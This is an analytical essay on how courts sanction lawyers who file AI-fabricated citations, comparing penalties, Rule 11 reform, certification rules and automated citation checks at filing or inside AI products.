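In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a fight over a family winery in Oregon, the client lost her case as well. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that over five months her side filed three briefs with 15 fake citations and eight fabricated quotations. The defendants served a proposed Rule 11 motion, which gave her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, a chance to withdraw the briefs. According to Vaquill AI, he refused to agree to sanctions, then filed amended briefs that omitted the fake citations but kept the statements of law they had supported. The judge called this an attempted "coverup"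 and permanently dismissed the client's $12 million claims. According to the ABA Journal, he said that if any misuse of AI justified ending a case, this one did.

The two lawyers on her side also had to pay $94,704 for legal fees and $15,500 in penalties, a total of $110,204. The penalties were $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation. Oregon's state appeals court uses a similar scale for its fines but can depart from it. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* describes a fine that could have reached $16,500 for a lawyer with serious health problems. Fines set on such a scale are predictable and rise with the number of errors, but not with the harm each one does.

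Brigandi was not licensed in Oregon, so a local attorney joined him on the case. According to Law360's *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky et al*, the local attorney's share was about $14,000 because he had "failed to meaningfully participate in the case".

English courts have a similar range of penalties. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases together under the name *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister in training had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim against a London council, and a judge had earlier ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

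The High Court found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison. She had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it. The judges decided against starting proceedings, partly because she was so junior. They did not consider contempt for the solicitor, who had not known the cases were false. They referred both lawyers to their regulators. The English judges made contempt depend on what the lawyer knew, whereas Manasco treated a complete failure to check as equivalent to bad faith.

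### Candour after discovery

After someone spots a false citation, the lawyer responsible can still admit to using AI or hide it. In Oregon, that choice largely determines how the state bar disciplines the lawyer, according to the public broadcaster OPB (2026). A lawyer who discloses the use of AI may get little more than a warning, while one who hides it risks a fine, suspension or disbarment. The pattern is less clear in six federal cases.

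| Case | Errors | Lawyers' response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson* | Five false citations | Admitted them and apologised | Reprimand, removal from the case, bar referral |
| *Farris* | Three invented quotations, two misstated cases | Prompt and candid | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case, referral for possible discipline |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | 21 false quotations and other misstatements | Evasive | $2,500 |
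| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Several nonexistent cases, other misstatements | Denied using AI, then called it possible | $2,500 each, six-month suspension from that court |
| *Couvrette* | 15 nonexistent cases, eight false quotations | Attempted a cover-up | $110,204 in total, claims dismissed |
| *Whiting* | More than two dozen false citations and statements | Refused to answer the court's questions | $15,000 each, opponents' fees, double costs |

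Candid lawyers did not always fare better. The candid lawyers in *Johnson* and *Farris* were removed from their cases, while the lawyer in *Fletcher* paid $2,500 for answers that the court found "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable", according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026). But these cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of candour. Both lawyers in *Whiting*, for example, had been disciplined for dishonesty before.

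The judges' own explanations are better evidence. In *Fletcher*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) found that the lawyer had used AI to draft a substantial part, if not all, of her brief. Vaquill AI quotes the opinion as saying that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility. The judges in *Lnu* said they imposed discipline for a "repeated failure of candor", after one lawyer had told them three times that AI was not used. In *Whiting*, Bush cited the lawyers' refusal to explain their citations as a reason to find bad faith.

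Reducing the penalty for lawyers who admit their errors saves work, because nobody has to prove what a lawyer admits. But the reduction comes only after somebody has found the error. A lawyer deciding whether to spend an hour checking citations will weigh that hour against the penalty for a prompt confession, rather than the penalty for a cover-up, because confessing is always an option. If the penalty for confessing is light, the lawyer has less reason to check.

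### Careless errors that do little harm

In *Reasonable or Overreach*, Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), a retired judge and a law professor, argue that *Johnson* was too harsh. The motions were routine, real authorities supported the same points, and the prisoner's side lost little beyond the time it took to expose the errors. Two of the three lawyers did not know anyone had used AI. Artigliere and Hamilton accept that all three fell short, but they doubt that relying on an experienced colleague's edits amounts to bad faith. They note that judges have also withdrawn orders with false citations, generally without anyone treating the mistake as bad faith. They also worry that severe penalties will discourage lawyers from using helpful tools. They quote a Texas federal judge who thinks many of his colleagues have overreacted, since missing an AI model's mistake is much like missing a first-year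 lawyer's.

They propose instead that judges rate four things as low, medium or high: the harm, each lawyer's culpability, the lawyers' efforts to put things right, and the need for deterrence. Low or medium ratings would lead to a corrected filing, payment of the opponent's fees or training. Judges would remove lawyers from the case and refer them to the bar only if the ratings were high. They think this test might have produced lighter penalties in *Johnson*, which would have differed between the three lawyers. They contrast the case with *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which a retired judge serving as special master made two law firms pay about $31,000 but declined to punish or name any individual lawyer.

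*Lacey* also shows how much the harm depends on luck. Rodriguez recounts that the fake authorities persuaded, or at least intrigued, the special master, who only learned that they did not exist when he looked them up. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court issued an order that relied on nonexistent decisions, and the wife had to appeal.

Butler Snow had asked for leniency in *Johnson*, arguing that its legal points were correct. Manasco refused, calling this "a stroke of pure luck". She wrote that leniency would make unverified AI more tempting to lawyers who are already confident in their legal conclusions. Those lawyers probably see the least reason to check. If the penalty depended on whether the legal points were correct, they would face it only when they turned out to be wrong.

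This is a good reason to ignore luck, but it does not show that the penalty had to be so severe. Manasco inferred from the number of cases that fines had failed, but that number is weak evidence while AI use is growing. Her decision to punish all three lawyers is easier to defend as a deterrent. None of them checked the citations, and a lawyer who can escape punishment by blaming a colleague has less reason to check. The drawback is that three lawyers may all check the same citation in a routine motion.

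Artigliere and Hamilton warned that *Johnson* might start a trend towards harsher sanctions. In *State National v. Dimon Treadwell USA* (2026), a federal court cited *Johnson* to support the view that fake legal authority requires a serious sanction. But courts do not all agree. A month earlier, the penalty in *Fletcher* was only $2,500.

### Gaps in Rule 11

Other critics think Rule 11 is too weak. Jessica Gunder, a law professor, argued in a 2024 article that it was no match for generative AI. According to Rodriguez's summary, Gunder pointed to the rule's exclusion of discovery, its safe harbour and the obstacles to judges acting on their own. She expected courts to withhold sanctions unless lawyers knew their statements were false or were deliberately indifferent to obvious facts.

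She was partly right. Manasco could not use Rule 11 because it does not cover discovery, and Cohen's lawyer escaped a sanction because he had not acted in bad faith. But Rodriguez counts more than forty instances of courts using Rule 11 to sanction lawyers for citing hallucinated law, including some lawyers who had not meant to mislead anyone. Judges avoided the safe harbour by issuing their own show-cause orders.

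Rodriguez would keep and strengthen the rule. He proposes an objective test regardless of how the process starts, so that a judge in New York could penalise honest carelessness. He would also abolish the 21-day wait for papers that cite nonexistent authorities. He argues that opponents who find a fake case and want their costs back must now keep quiet for three weeks, and that they recover nothing if the filer withdraws the citation. Under his draft, they could file a motion at once, with a sworn account of their search for the case. Withdrawal could reduce the sanction but would not prevent it.

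His other main change would let judges award legal fees when they act without a motion. The judge in a case like *Mata* could then compensate the airline's side. Some judges already make such awards, and one in Michigan preferred that the money go to the party most directly injured. The change could also lead to more litigation about sanctions, one of the complaints about the 1983 version of the rule. The *Fletcher* appeal itself challenged earlier fee awards, which the Fifth Circuit (2026) set aside six weeks before it penalised the lawyer for her brief.

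The effect of abolishing the safe harbour is less certain. The waiting period is unfair to an opponent who has already paid for the search, but it gives the filer a strong reason to withdraw a false citation quickly. Much also depends on which errors the change would cover. Rodriguez's draft covers "non-existent legal authorities", while his explanatory note adds false quotations and "other false representations of law". Lawyers don't need three weeks to reconsider whether a case exists, but they often disagree in good faith about what a real case means. The New York appeals court adopted its bad-faith test partly because it feared that lawyers with no chance to correct a paper would hold back legitimate submissions. Under the broader version of Rodriguez's proposal, New York lawyers would lose both the bad-faith test and the safe harbour in disputes over what a real case means.

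Rodriguez proposes no change to the exclusion of discovery motions, so a judge faced with the *Johnson* filings would still have to rely on inherent power.

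## The case for gates

Supporters of gates object that a sanction comes after most of the damage. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The award made the right people pay, but the opposing lawyers had already spent time on cases that did not exist. They would not have had to do that work if the court's filing system had refused the brief.

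A penalty also works only on people who think they might incur it, while a gate stops a fake citation whatever the filer believes. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour that costs $100, and the lawyer believes that one AI-drafted brief in a thousand contains a fake case and that opponents notice half of them. A $5,000 penalty then has an expected cost of $2.50, and the penalty would have to be $200,000 to make the check worthwhile. If the lawyer knew that the true rate was one brief in five, the expected cost would be $500, and the $5,000 penalty would be more than enough. By his own account, Schwartz never thought a case could be made up, so no penalty would have been large enough to make him check.

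A gate also doesn't require anyone to establish fault. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which one brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough, could not explain where the cases came from, and denied that generative AI had written the passage. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court never determined their origin. The court referred her to its disciplinary counsel and struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, so her client lost those arguments too. A lookup before filing would have shown that neither case existed, and she could have replaced them.

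### Prohibition and structure

Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, made the general argument long before lawyers used chatbots. Legislatures usually respond to unwanted behaviour by prohibiting it and punishing those who are caught, an approach he calls fiat. The alternative, structure, changes the setting so that the behaviour becomes harder or less rewarding. He imagines a post office that collects letters in open wicker baskets, where nosy neighbours keep reading them. Under fiat, the police would watch a few baskets and judges would severely punish the few people caught. The post office actually relies on structure. It uses steel boxes with hinged openings, which hardly anyone tries to break into.

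Cheng divides structure into two types. Type I makes violations easier to detect, as a surveillance camera does, but still relies on someone to punish offenders. Type II makes the act itself difficult, so it doesn't need police. A hard gate on citations is Type II, while a rule that only makes fake citations easier to spot is Type I, even if its supporters call it prevention.

Cheng's argument is strongest for minor offences that ordinary people commit often and rarely get caught for, such as speeding. Fabricated citations fit that description only partly, because opponents look for them and most lawyers find them embarrassing. Income tax is a closer parallel. Cheng reports that compliance is far higher for wages, from which employers withhold tax, than for income that nobody reports or withholds tax from. This is partly because a government can supervise large employers much more easily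 than every taxpayer. Courts' filing systems and AI companies are also few compared with the people who write briefs.

There are five main places to put a citation check.

| Design | Who runs it | What happens to a fake citation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication folder | Court | The system rejects the brief because no copy of the case is attached | Proposal |
| Hyperlink rule | Filer | The filer finds no page to link to | Ontario courts require links; the US model rule is a proposal |
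| Database lookup at e-filing | Court | The system rejects or flags the citation | Software on sale; no court is known to reject briefs automatically |
| Check inside a law firm | Firm | The firm holds the draft until someone resolves the problem | Available, voluntary |
| Check built into an AI product | AI company | The product removes or marks the citation | Partly available, voluntary |

### Attaching or linking every case

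Walter's proposal in the National Law Review would require lawyers to save each case as they read it and upload the collection, which he calls an authentication folder, with the brief. The e-filing system would look for a file matching each citation in the brief's table of authorities and reject the brief if one was missing. If a chatbot had invented some of the cases, the lawyer would discover this when trying to find the opinions.

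A fake case cited in the argument but not listed in the table would get through, so the system would have to check the whole brief. It would also need its own source of judicial opinions, because a chatbot can fabricate the opinion as well as the citation, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*. But a court with such a source could look up the citations directly, so the uploaded copies would add little.

Walter accepts that the folder would take filers' time and enlarge the record, but he considers downloading each case a simple step that needs no advanced research tools. Ontario has been moving in the opposite direction. Lawyers there file copies of their cases in a "book of authorities", but under the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Regional Direction* on civil cases, they may include a copy only if the case is missing from the public databases, and must link to it otherwise.

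Oliver Roberts, who co-directs an AI programme at Washington University's law school in St. Louis, wants American courts to require links as well. His model rule, in *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (National Law Review, 2025), covers every decision, statute and regulation a brief cites. Each link must work at the time of filing and lead to a government site or a reputable legal database. Roberts expects lawyers to catch a fake case when they look for the page and can't find it. But the rule does not require anyone to test the links, or require the filing system to reject a brief without them, so it is mostly Type I in Cheng's terms.

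In *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario case from May 2025, a lawyer filed a written argument with links under its fake citations. One link led to a real decision about commercial real estate and another to an error page, according to the judgment reproduced in Sookman (2025). Apparently nobody in her office had clicked on them. She then relied on the cases in oral argument. When the judge found that the links did not work, he searched for the cases himself. Ontario also required her to certify that her authorities were authentic, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Deterring AI Hallucinations*. The links helped the judge find the fake cases but did not prevent the lawyer from using them in court.

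Maulsby, who represented Schwartz after *Mata*, told Law360 that AI tools can invent web addresses. He also said that most leading legal AI products already supply links that lawyers neglect to check. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks to Curb Fake AI Legal Cases* (2026) adds that a working link does not prove that the quoted words are on the page.

A court could solve part of this problem by having software follow each link and compare the case name on the page with the name in the brief. That would have caught both bad links in *Ko v. Li*. It would not work for pages behind a password, which is one reason paid databases are a problem for Roberts's rule. Daniel Ho, a senior fellow at Stanford, supports mandatory links in principle but worries that many lead to expensive databases that some lawyers cannot open. Ontario avoids this by requiring links to a free site. Most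 Canadian decisions are on CanLII, a free non-profit database that covers every Canadian jurisdiction. Liu and colleagues point out that free American databases still have gaps.

Roberts answers with exemptions. Lawyers may omit a link if they certify that the case is not reasonably available online, or that linking would be an undue burden because of their office technology or for other good cause. These exemptions protect small firms and real but obscure cases. They also let a careless lawyer certify that a fake case is merely hard to find, which is what Schwartz assumed about his.

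Software can do most of the linking. A reader's comment on Slaw's *Trouble in Digital Court Paradise* describes Lexbox, a tool that automatically adds CanLII links to a brief. But a lawyer who uses it no longer searches for each case's page, and will discover a fake case only by noticing that its citation has no link. Another reader complains about an Ontario judge who held that a motion could not succeed because it lacked hyperlinks, which the parties could not have known were required. Automatic rejection would be better for the filer in such a case, who would learn of the omission in time to correct it.

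No American court had formally adopted Roberts's rule by March 2026, according to Law360. The nearest precedent he cites is a 2020 order from New York's Commercial Division, a court for business disputes. The order lets judges require links to legal authorities and encourages links when judges don't require them. eDiscovery Today repeats a report that Illinois would be the first court system to adopt Roberts's rule, but the Illinois policy that Walter described in June was non-binding guidance under which existing professional rules were sufficient.

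### Looking citations up at filing

A court could spare filers most of this work by looking up the citations itself. When a lawyer submitted a brief, software would extract each citation, search a database of decisions, compare the case names, and report any failures straight away. The filer would need no copies, links or subscriptions.

The tools needed to build a gate already exist. Developers can build Free Law Project's lookup into their own software, according to Hicks. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* advertises a product that screens documents as a court receives them and sends every flag to a member of staff, who confirms or dismisses it. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts explore screening at or before filing. They compare it to a project in which Stanford and Los Angeles County use AI tools to look for defects in default judgments, which courts enter against people who do not respond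 to a lawsuit. The federal courts also plan to modernise their electronic dockets, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. Building a lookup into the new system would probably be cheaper than adding one later.

So far, though, American courts have preferred certification rules such as Florida's. *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21* (Barksdale, 2026), a federal magistrate judge's proposal, would add to Rule 11 a certification that the cited authorities exist. Like Florida's rule, it does not include a check at filing.

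People could get past a citation lookup by attaching a real citation to an invented holding, or by filing a scanned image that the software cannot read. Careless filers are unlikely to submit an unreadable scan, but whenever AI misdescribes a real case, it gives them a real citation with a false holding.

A false alarm could do serious harm. If a lawyer files a brief twenty minutes before a deadline and the system rejects it because a genuine decision it cites is missing from the database, the client could lose the case. Rule 5(d)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already forbids clerks to refuse a paper solely because it is in the wrong form. Its drafters had a similar concern, that refusals would make litigants miss deadlines. A federal court that wanted a hard gate might have to amend that rule first.

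A better design would record the time of the first submission and then hold the brief for perhaps two days. During that time the filer could correct the citation, upload a copy of the case, or certify that it exists. Walter's folder would be useful here, because lawyers would need to attach only the few cases that the lookup could not find. The opponent's time to respond would have to start when the court releases the brief. Emergency motions can't wait two days, so the court would have to accept those briefs immediately and show the judge the flags. How much work this would create depends on how often the software flags genuine cases.

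### Litigants without lawyers

Most court decisions on AI-fabricated material involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks. Roberts's rule would exempt them unless a judge ordered otherwise, so even if it worked perfectly, it would not address most of the problem. An e-filing check would also miss the many who file on paper. The federal rules committees are seeking public comment on proposed amendments about electronic filing by self-represented litigants (U.S. Courts, 2026). If more of these litigants file electronically, the check will reach more of them. Clerks could also run it on the paper filings they scan.

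A lookup by the court could help these litigants more than it burdens them. They are the least able to check a citation, and Liu and colleagues report that the instructions courts give them do not mention hallucinations or the penalties for filing them. If the court told a tenant that it could not find two of the cases she cited, she would learn about the problem before her landlord's lawyer did. Blocking her brief is riskier, because she may not know how to contest a mistaken block or where to find another case to cite. For pro se litigants, the case for a soft gate is therefore stronger than the case for a hard one, at least until the database is nearly complete.

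### Checks before the brief reaches the court

Law firms can check citations themselves without waiting for courts to act. Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* describes software that audits citations while a lawyer is still drafting. The company tested it on 68 federal filings, containing 2,073 citations in total, that had already led to sanctions or admonishments. This sample can show whether the software finds known errors, but not how many false alarms a careful firm would face.

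A policy that tells lawyers to run such software is only advice. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chairman of its AI subcommittee still submitted a filing with nonexistent quotations. When someone pointed this out, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct what the filing said about the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

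To turn its policy into a gate, a firm has to control filing. It could give the court password only to a filing clerk, who would submit nothing without a clean report on the final version. A report on an earlier draft would not be enough, because errors can be added later. In *Johnson*, a partner added the false citations to motions that a colleague had already written. The clerk arrangement fails if lawyers keep their own passwords, and it is impossible for a sole practitioner, who would be both the lawyer and the clerk.

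An AI company could intervene even earlier by having its product look up each citation before the user sees it and remove or mark any it cannot find. Hicks describes a connector that lets several popular AI assistants search Free Law Project's database, but users must set it up themselves, and those who think chatbots are reliable have little reason to. Liu and colleagues want companies to build verification into their free models. They also suggest that a model should decline legal work it cannot do well, or pass it to a more capable model.

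Built-in checks would reach pro se litigants and lawyers in small firms, and they would require no effort from users. They would not help someone who switched to a product without such checks, and they cannot access some databases. CanLII, for example, does not allow automated access by AI agents.

Cheng's theory suggests why companies may not do enough of this voluntarily. Shops put goods on open display because it increases impulse buying. It also encourages theft, but the public pays for the police and courts that deal with the thieves. An AI company is in a similar position if a model that always produces an answer attracts more users. When one of those users cites a fake case in a court filing, the user, the opponent and the court bear most of the cost. Cheng would use the law to make the company take the precaution, because the company can do so most cheaply.

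### Control without deliberation

Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has an objection to regulating behaviour through structure that would hold even if every check were accurate. In *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Tien imagines a neighbourhood where drug dealers use coin payphones because nobody can trace the calls to their homes. A threat of prison is meant to change what the dealers want to do, whereas removing the phones takes the option away from them and everybody else. A visitor who can't find a phone may not realise that someone decided to remove it, and so has nobody to complain to.

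An ordinary prohibition needs people to enforce it. Police officers and prosecutors can decide that a case is not worth pursuing, and defendants can argue in public that the rule is unjust. Tien regards this process as part of what makes a rule law. Equipment enforces a rule without this process, so a bad rule can survive because nobody notices it.

Much of this does not apply to a citation check that a court adopts openly and lets filers appeal. A lawyer who receives a rejection notice knows that a rule exists, which citation failed the check, and whom to ask for an override. The rule is also uncontroversial, since nobody argues that lawyers should be free to cite invented cases. But the appeal has to be quick, because a clerk's answer that takes a week is of very little use to a lawyer whose filing is due tonight.

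Even a quick appeal would not reveal every mistake. A lawyer whose genuine but obscure case was rejected might replace it with a better-known one rather than appeal, and the judge would never learn that the check was wrong. If many lawyers did this, the contents of a database would influence which decisions they cite, although no court had decided that it should. Courts could reduce this risk by publishing rejected citations and the result of each appeal so that outsiders could look for patterns, but these records would not show which cases lawyers had stopped citing.

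Tien's objection is stronger against checks inside AI products. If a chatbot silently omits every case it cannot verify, users do not know that anything is missing. A company chose the database, and users have no clerk to ask for an override. A product that marked doubtful citations but left them visible would avoid most of this problem, but it would be a soft gate, which users could ignore.

Public enforcement also teaches people who were not involved. Castel's order in *Mata* showed the whole profession what ChatGPT could do, whereas a rejection notice would have reached only Schwartz and LoDuca. Cheng raises the related worry that structure can weaken people's sense of responsibility for their own conduct. Physical speed controls on some roads might make drivers less careful on others. Similarly, lawyers who expect the court to catch invented cases might read the real ones less carefully.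 Cheng considers this an open empirical question, and either way would keep penalties for the violations that structure fails to prevent.

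## The case for using both, and the place of certification rules

Cheng, who argues for gates, would keep penalties for whatever a gate fails to stop. Brescia (2024), in *New Governance and New Technologies*, starts from sanctions and argues for adding rules that apply before filing. He accepts that sanctions deter, but punishing a lawyer does not give back the time the judge or the opponent lost. He also worries that if the judge is overworked and the opponent has no lawyer, a fake case could go unchecked into a decision, and other courts could then follow it. Shavell's model supports using both in principle, since a minimum standard together with liability can do better than either alone.

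Brescia's examples of rules that apply before filing are weaker than the standard in that model. They include warnings, duties to disclose AI use, certificates of accuracy and bans on AI. Under most of these rules, the court receives a promise that it can enforce only later, so how much his combination adds to sanctions alone depends on how well those promises prevent errors.

He sees the variety of the rules as an advantage. Under the theory of New Governance, regulators and the people they regulate work out rules together, try different versions and revise them as they learn. Courts have revised their rules considerably since he wrote, and several now focus more on whether filers' citations are correct than on whether they used AI.

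### What filers certify

Hawaii's federal court adopted its rule in November 2023, according to the law firm Cades Schutte (2024). The rule covers text from AI and text from people paid to write material that isn't tailored to the case. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Hawaii Supreme Court Current AI Rules Are Enough* (2025) described it as still in force in December 2025.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska required an AI certificate with every brief. Its *Summary of 2025 Proposed Amendments to Local Rules for Public Comment* (2025) proposes dropping that requirement and keeping the certificate for word limits only. People who use generative AI would still have to verify their filings and could face consequences if they did not. Walter's article of June 2026 still lists Nebraska as a certification court, apparently based on the earlier text.

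Judge Vernon Broderick of the federal court in Manhattan has required disclosure of AI use and a certificate since October 2025. New York's state courts took the opposite view of disclosure in the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). The order's policy is that filers should not have to disclose AI use, because the duty to file accurate papers applies with or without AI. It offers a model certification rule, which each court may adopt or ignore.

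Local courts in Florida had adopted their own disclosure and certification orders. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026) replaced this "patchwork" from 15 June with one promise that every signer makes, and barred local courts from adding their own AI certificates. The 18th Judicial Circuit rescinded its order within days (*2026 Admin Order 26-24*, 2026).

| Court | Who certifies | What they certify | Possible result of a breach |
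|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii (federal) | Lawyers and pro se litigants who file AI-generated or untailored paid material | That they relied on an "unverified source" and that the material is not fictitious | Sanctions |
| Nebraska (federal), earlier rule | Anyone who files a brief | That they drafted it without generative AI, or that a human signatory verified all generated text and citations | Sanctions, striking the brief |
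| Judge Broderick (federal) | Anyone who drafts with generative AI | That they independently reviewed the AI-drafted parts and complied with Rule 11 | Striking the document, sanctions, other remedies |
| New York state courts that adopt the model rule | Anyone who prepares a paper with an AI tool | That they reviewed the paper and that it contains nothing fabricated | Sanctions, other remedies |
| Florida (state) | Everyone who signs a filing | That the authorities exist and are accurately cited | Anything from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal |

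Judges differ on what to do about a missing certificate. In *Bonsignore*, a tax case, Judge Broderick told the parties to identify any documents they had prepared with AI and warned that he would strike those without a certificate, according to a tracker of court orders kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Ropes & Gray also reports that a Nebraska judge declined to strike an uncertified brief from a plaintiff without a lawyer, because it contained no "substantive misrepresentations of law". The Nebraska judge's approach makes more sense if the aim is accuracy, because striking every uncertified filing would remove some accurate briefs while leaving in false ones that have a certificate.

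Some courts decided against such a rule. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, proposed a certificate worded almost the same as Nebraska's. One objection, published in The Texas Lawbook, was that the certificate duplicated existing rules and might lead to side disputes about AI use. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 after many lawyers had called it redundant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024). In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers that they must already check their filings and that "I used AI" would be no excuse.

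The Illinois Supreme Court's guidance advised judges not to require disclosure of AI use, but several Illinois judges require it, as Walter reports in the National Law Review. The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court set its own terms for lawyers and self-represented litigants in its *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025).

No national rule requires a citation certificate, and Barksdale's proposed addition to Rule 11 is still only a suggestion.

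### Does a certificate add anything to Rule 11?

Walter sees no reason why a certification rule would deter anyone, because a lawyer who recklessly files unverified citations already violates Rule 11. Case law supports his point that lawyers already have a duty to check their citations. In *Park v. Kim*, which Brescia describes, a lawyer had trusted ChatGPT, and the federal appeals court in New York held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read their authorities and so confirm that they exist. The Fifth Circuit also penalised the lawyer in *Fletcher* without any AI rule.

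The duty is not new for a lawyer filing an ordinary civil motion in a federal trial court, but it may be new elsewhere. Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions like those in *Johnson v. Dunn*, and it does not govern criminal cases, appeals or state courts. A local certification rule can cover every paper a court receives. Barksdale's version would be part of Rule 11, so it presumably would not cover discovery motions either.

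A certificate can also make fault easier to prove. Michael Cohen's lawyer escaped a sanction under New York's bad-faith standard. If he had signed a certificate saying he had checked each citation himself, he would have made a false statement about his own conduct that he could hardly have believed.

How much the promise helps depends on its wording. Under Florida's rule, signers vouch for a document's legal grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but their promise that the authorities exist has no such qualifier. A fake citation therefore breaches that promise whatever the signer believed, though it does not show that the signer lied. New York's model rule covers both points, because the signature certifies that a review took place and that the paper contains nothing fabricated. A standing order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of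 Georgia warns that mistake, lack of technical expertise and shortage of time typically do not count as good faith.

Disclosing AI use does much less for accuracy. It gives a court grounds to punish a lawyer who lies about AI, as in *Lnu v. Blanche*, but many people do not know when they have used it. Ropes & Gray describes a lawyer who filed three hallucinated cases in a brief drafted by a clerk "who used Google for legal research". If a form had asked her about AI, she might honestly have answered no. Broderick's rule requires no certificate from someone who uses AI only for research, so a lawyer could take an invented case from a chatbot and write the paragraph around it unaided without having to certify anything.

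Requiring disclosure also has drawbacks. *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* (2023) argues that broad orders can expose lawyers' confidential preparation and discourage the use of tools that make litigation cheaper. Lawyers must also check in each case whether the judge has an order and what it covers. The Institute for Justice (2024), a public-interest law firm, suggested that the Fifth Circuit adopt a narrower rule requiring filers to certify accuracy but not to disclose AI use. Florida and New York later took a similar position.

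The value of a reminder at signing is harder to judge. A line asking LoDuca to confirm that each case existed might have worked better than his general declaration, because it would have named the check he hadn't done. But lawyers sign many forms, and they soon stop reading a sentence that appears on every brief. Most have also already heard that chatbots invent cases.

Pro se litigants have more to gain. They account for about 60% of the 1,058 American cases that Charlotin had recorded by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In one that Brescia describes, *Kruse v. Karlen*, a man representing himself appealed a judgment awarding back wages to a former employee. Only two of his 24 case citations were genuine, and he had to pay part of her legal fees.

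Judges often give self-represented litigants only a warning the first time. Ropes & Gray lists at least five New York cases from 2025 in which judges did this after finding nonexistent authorities in pro se filings. If the warning came with the filing form, litigants would see it before they cited a fake case, and judges would have less reason to excuse them afterwards. Putting it on the form matters because a litigant who has never heard of standing orders is unlikely to look for one on a judge's web page. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California, in San Diego, introduced a standard form in January 2026, according to its *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025).

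### Tying the penalty to a check

A certificate only loosely connects sanctions to checks made beforehand. A court could connect them more closely by making the penalty depend on how the filer handled an actual check.

It could, for example, reduce the penalty for lawyers who ran an approved check, which would reassure cautious lawyers who want to use AI. But if the check is good, the discount adds little incentive to run it. Suppose one brief in 50 contains a fake case, somebody notices half of these, and the penalty is $5,000. The expected sanction is $50 per brief. A check that catches nine fakes in ten cuts this to $5, so a lawyer already saves $45 by running it. Halving the penalty for the fakes that get through saves only another $2.50.

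If the check caught only half of the fakes, running it would save $25 and the discount would save another $12.50. The discount is worth most to lawyers who use a poor check, so courts would have to be strict about which checks they approve. Even a check against the best databases can fail. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, took in the full text of *Varghese* from Castel's order and added links to its citations. They removed the text within a few days, but until then a lookup might have made the case appear real.

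A bigger danger is that lawyers will rely on the check instead of reading the cases. Suppose the same lawyer also faces an expected sanction of $100 for misdescribing real cases, which she can avoid by spending $80 worth of time reading them. She will read them. But if a clean report halves the penalty for every kind of error, the expected sanction falls to $50 and she will stop. Any reduction in the penalty should therefore apply only to the errors the check is meant to catch.

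Judges already show informal leniency, sometimes for the wrong reason. In *Perez v. Evans*, according to Ropes & Gray, a pro se plaintiff stated seventeen times that he was using ChatGPT and still filed hallucinated citations and quotations. Judge Broderick declined to sanction him, partly because of these admissions. This leniency encourages people to disclose AI use but gives them no reason to check the cases they cite.

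A court could also increase the penalty for filers who override a warning. Suppose its software flags a citation, and six in ten flags are correct. The court knows which citation to check, so if it always checks, a lawyer who files anyway faces an expected sanction of $3,000, even at the ordinary $5,000 penalty. The lawyer in the earlier example, who thought fake cases were very rare, put the expected sanction at $2.50 for the same penalty. Most of the deterrence comes from the warning, because it corrects the lawyer's belief about the risk and makes detection almost certain. The warning also makes a heavier penalty easier to justify, because someone who ignores a specific warning has a weak claim to good faith, even under New York's standard.

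The heavier penalty should apply only if the citation proves false. Otherwise, lawyers would be punished for citing genuine cases that are missing from the database. The rule would also have to cover people who avoid the check, for instance by submitting an unreadable scan.

A heavier penalty for ignoring a checker's flag could backfire if courts applied it to software that law firms install voluntarily. A firm that owned a checker and ignored a flag would fare worse than a firm that had never bought one, which gives firms a reason not to buy. The heavier penalty fits best with a check that the court runs on every filing.

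### Gates for past offenders

A third possibility is to require checks beforehand only from people who have already filed false citations. Judges in New York's federal courts have begun to set such conditions, according to Ropes & Gray. In *Button v. Doherty*, the plaintiffs had cited nonexistent cases and attributed statements to a magistrate judge who never made them. Judge John Cronan warned that if they used AI again, they would have to certify that they had personally reviewed each citation, and explain how.

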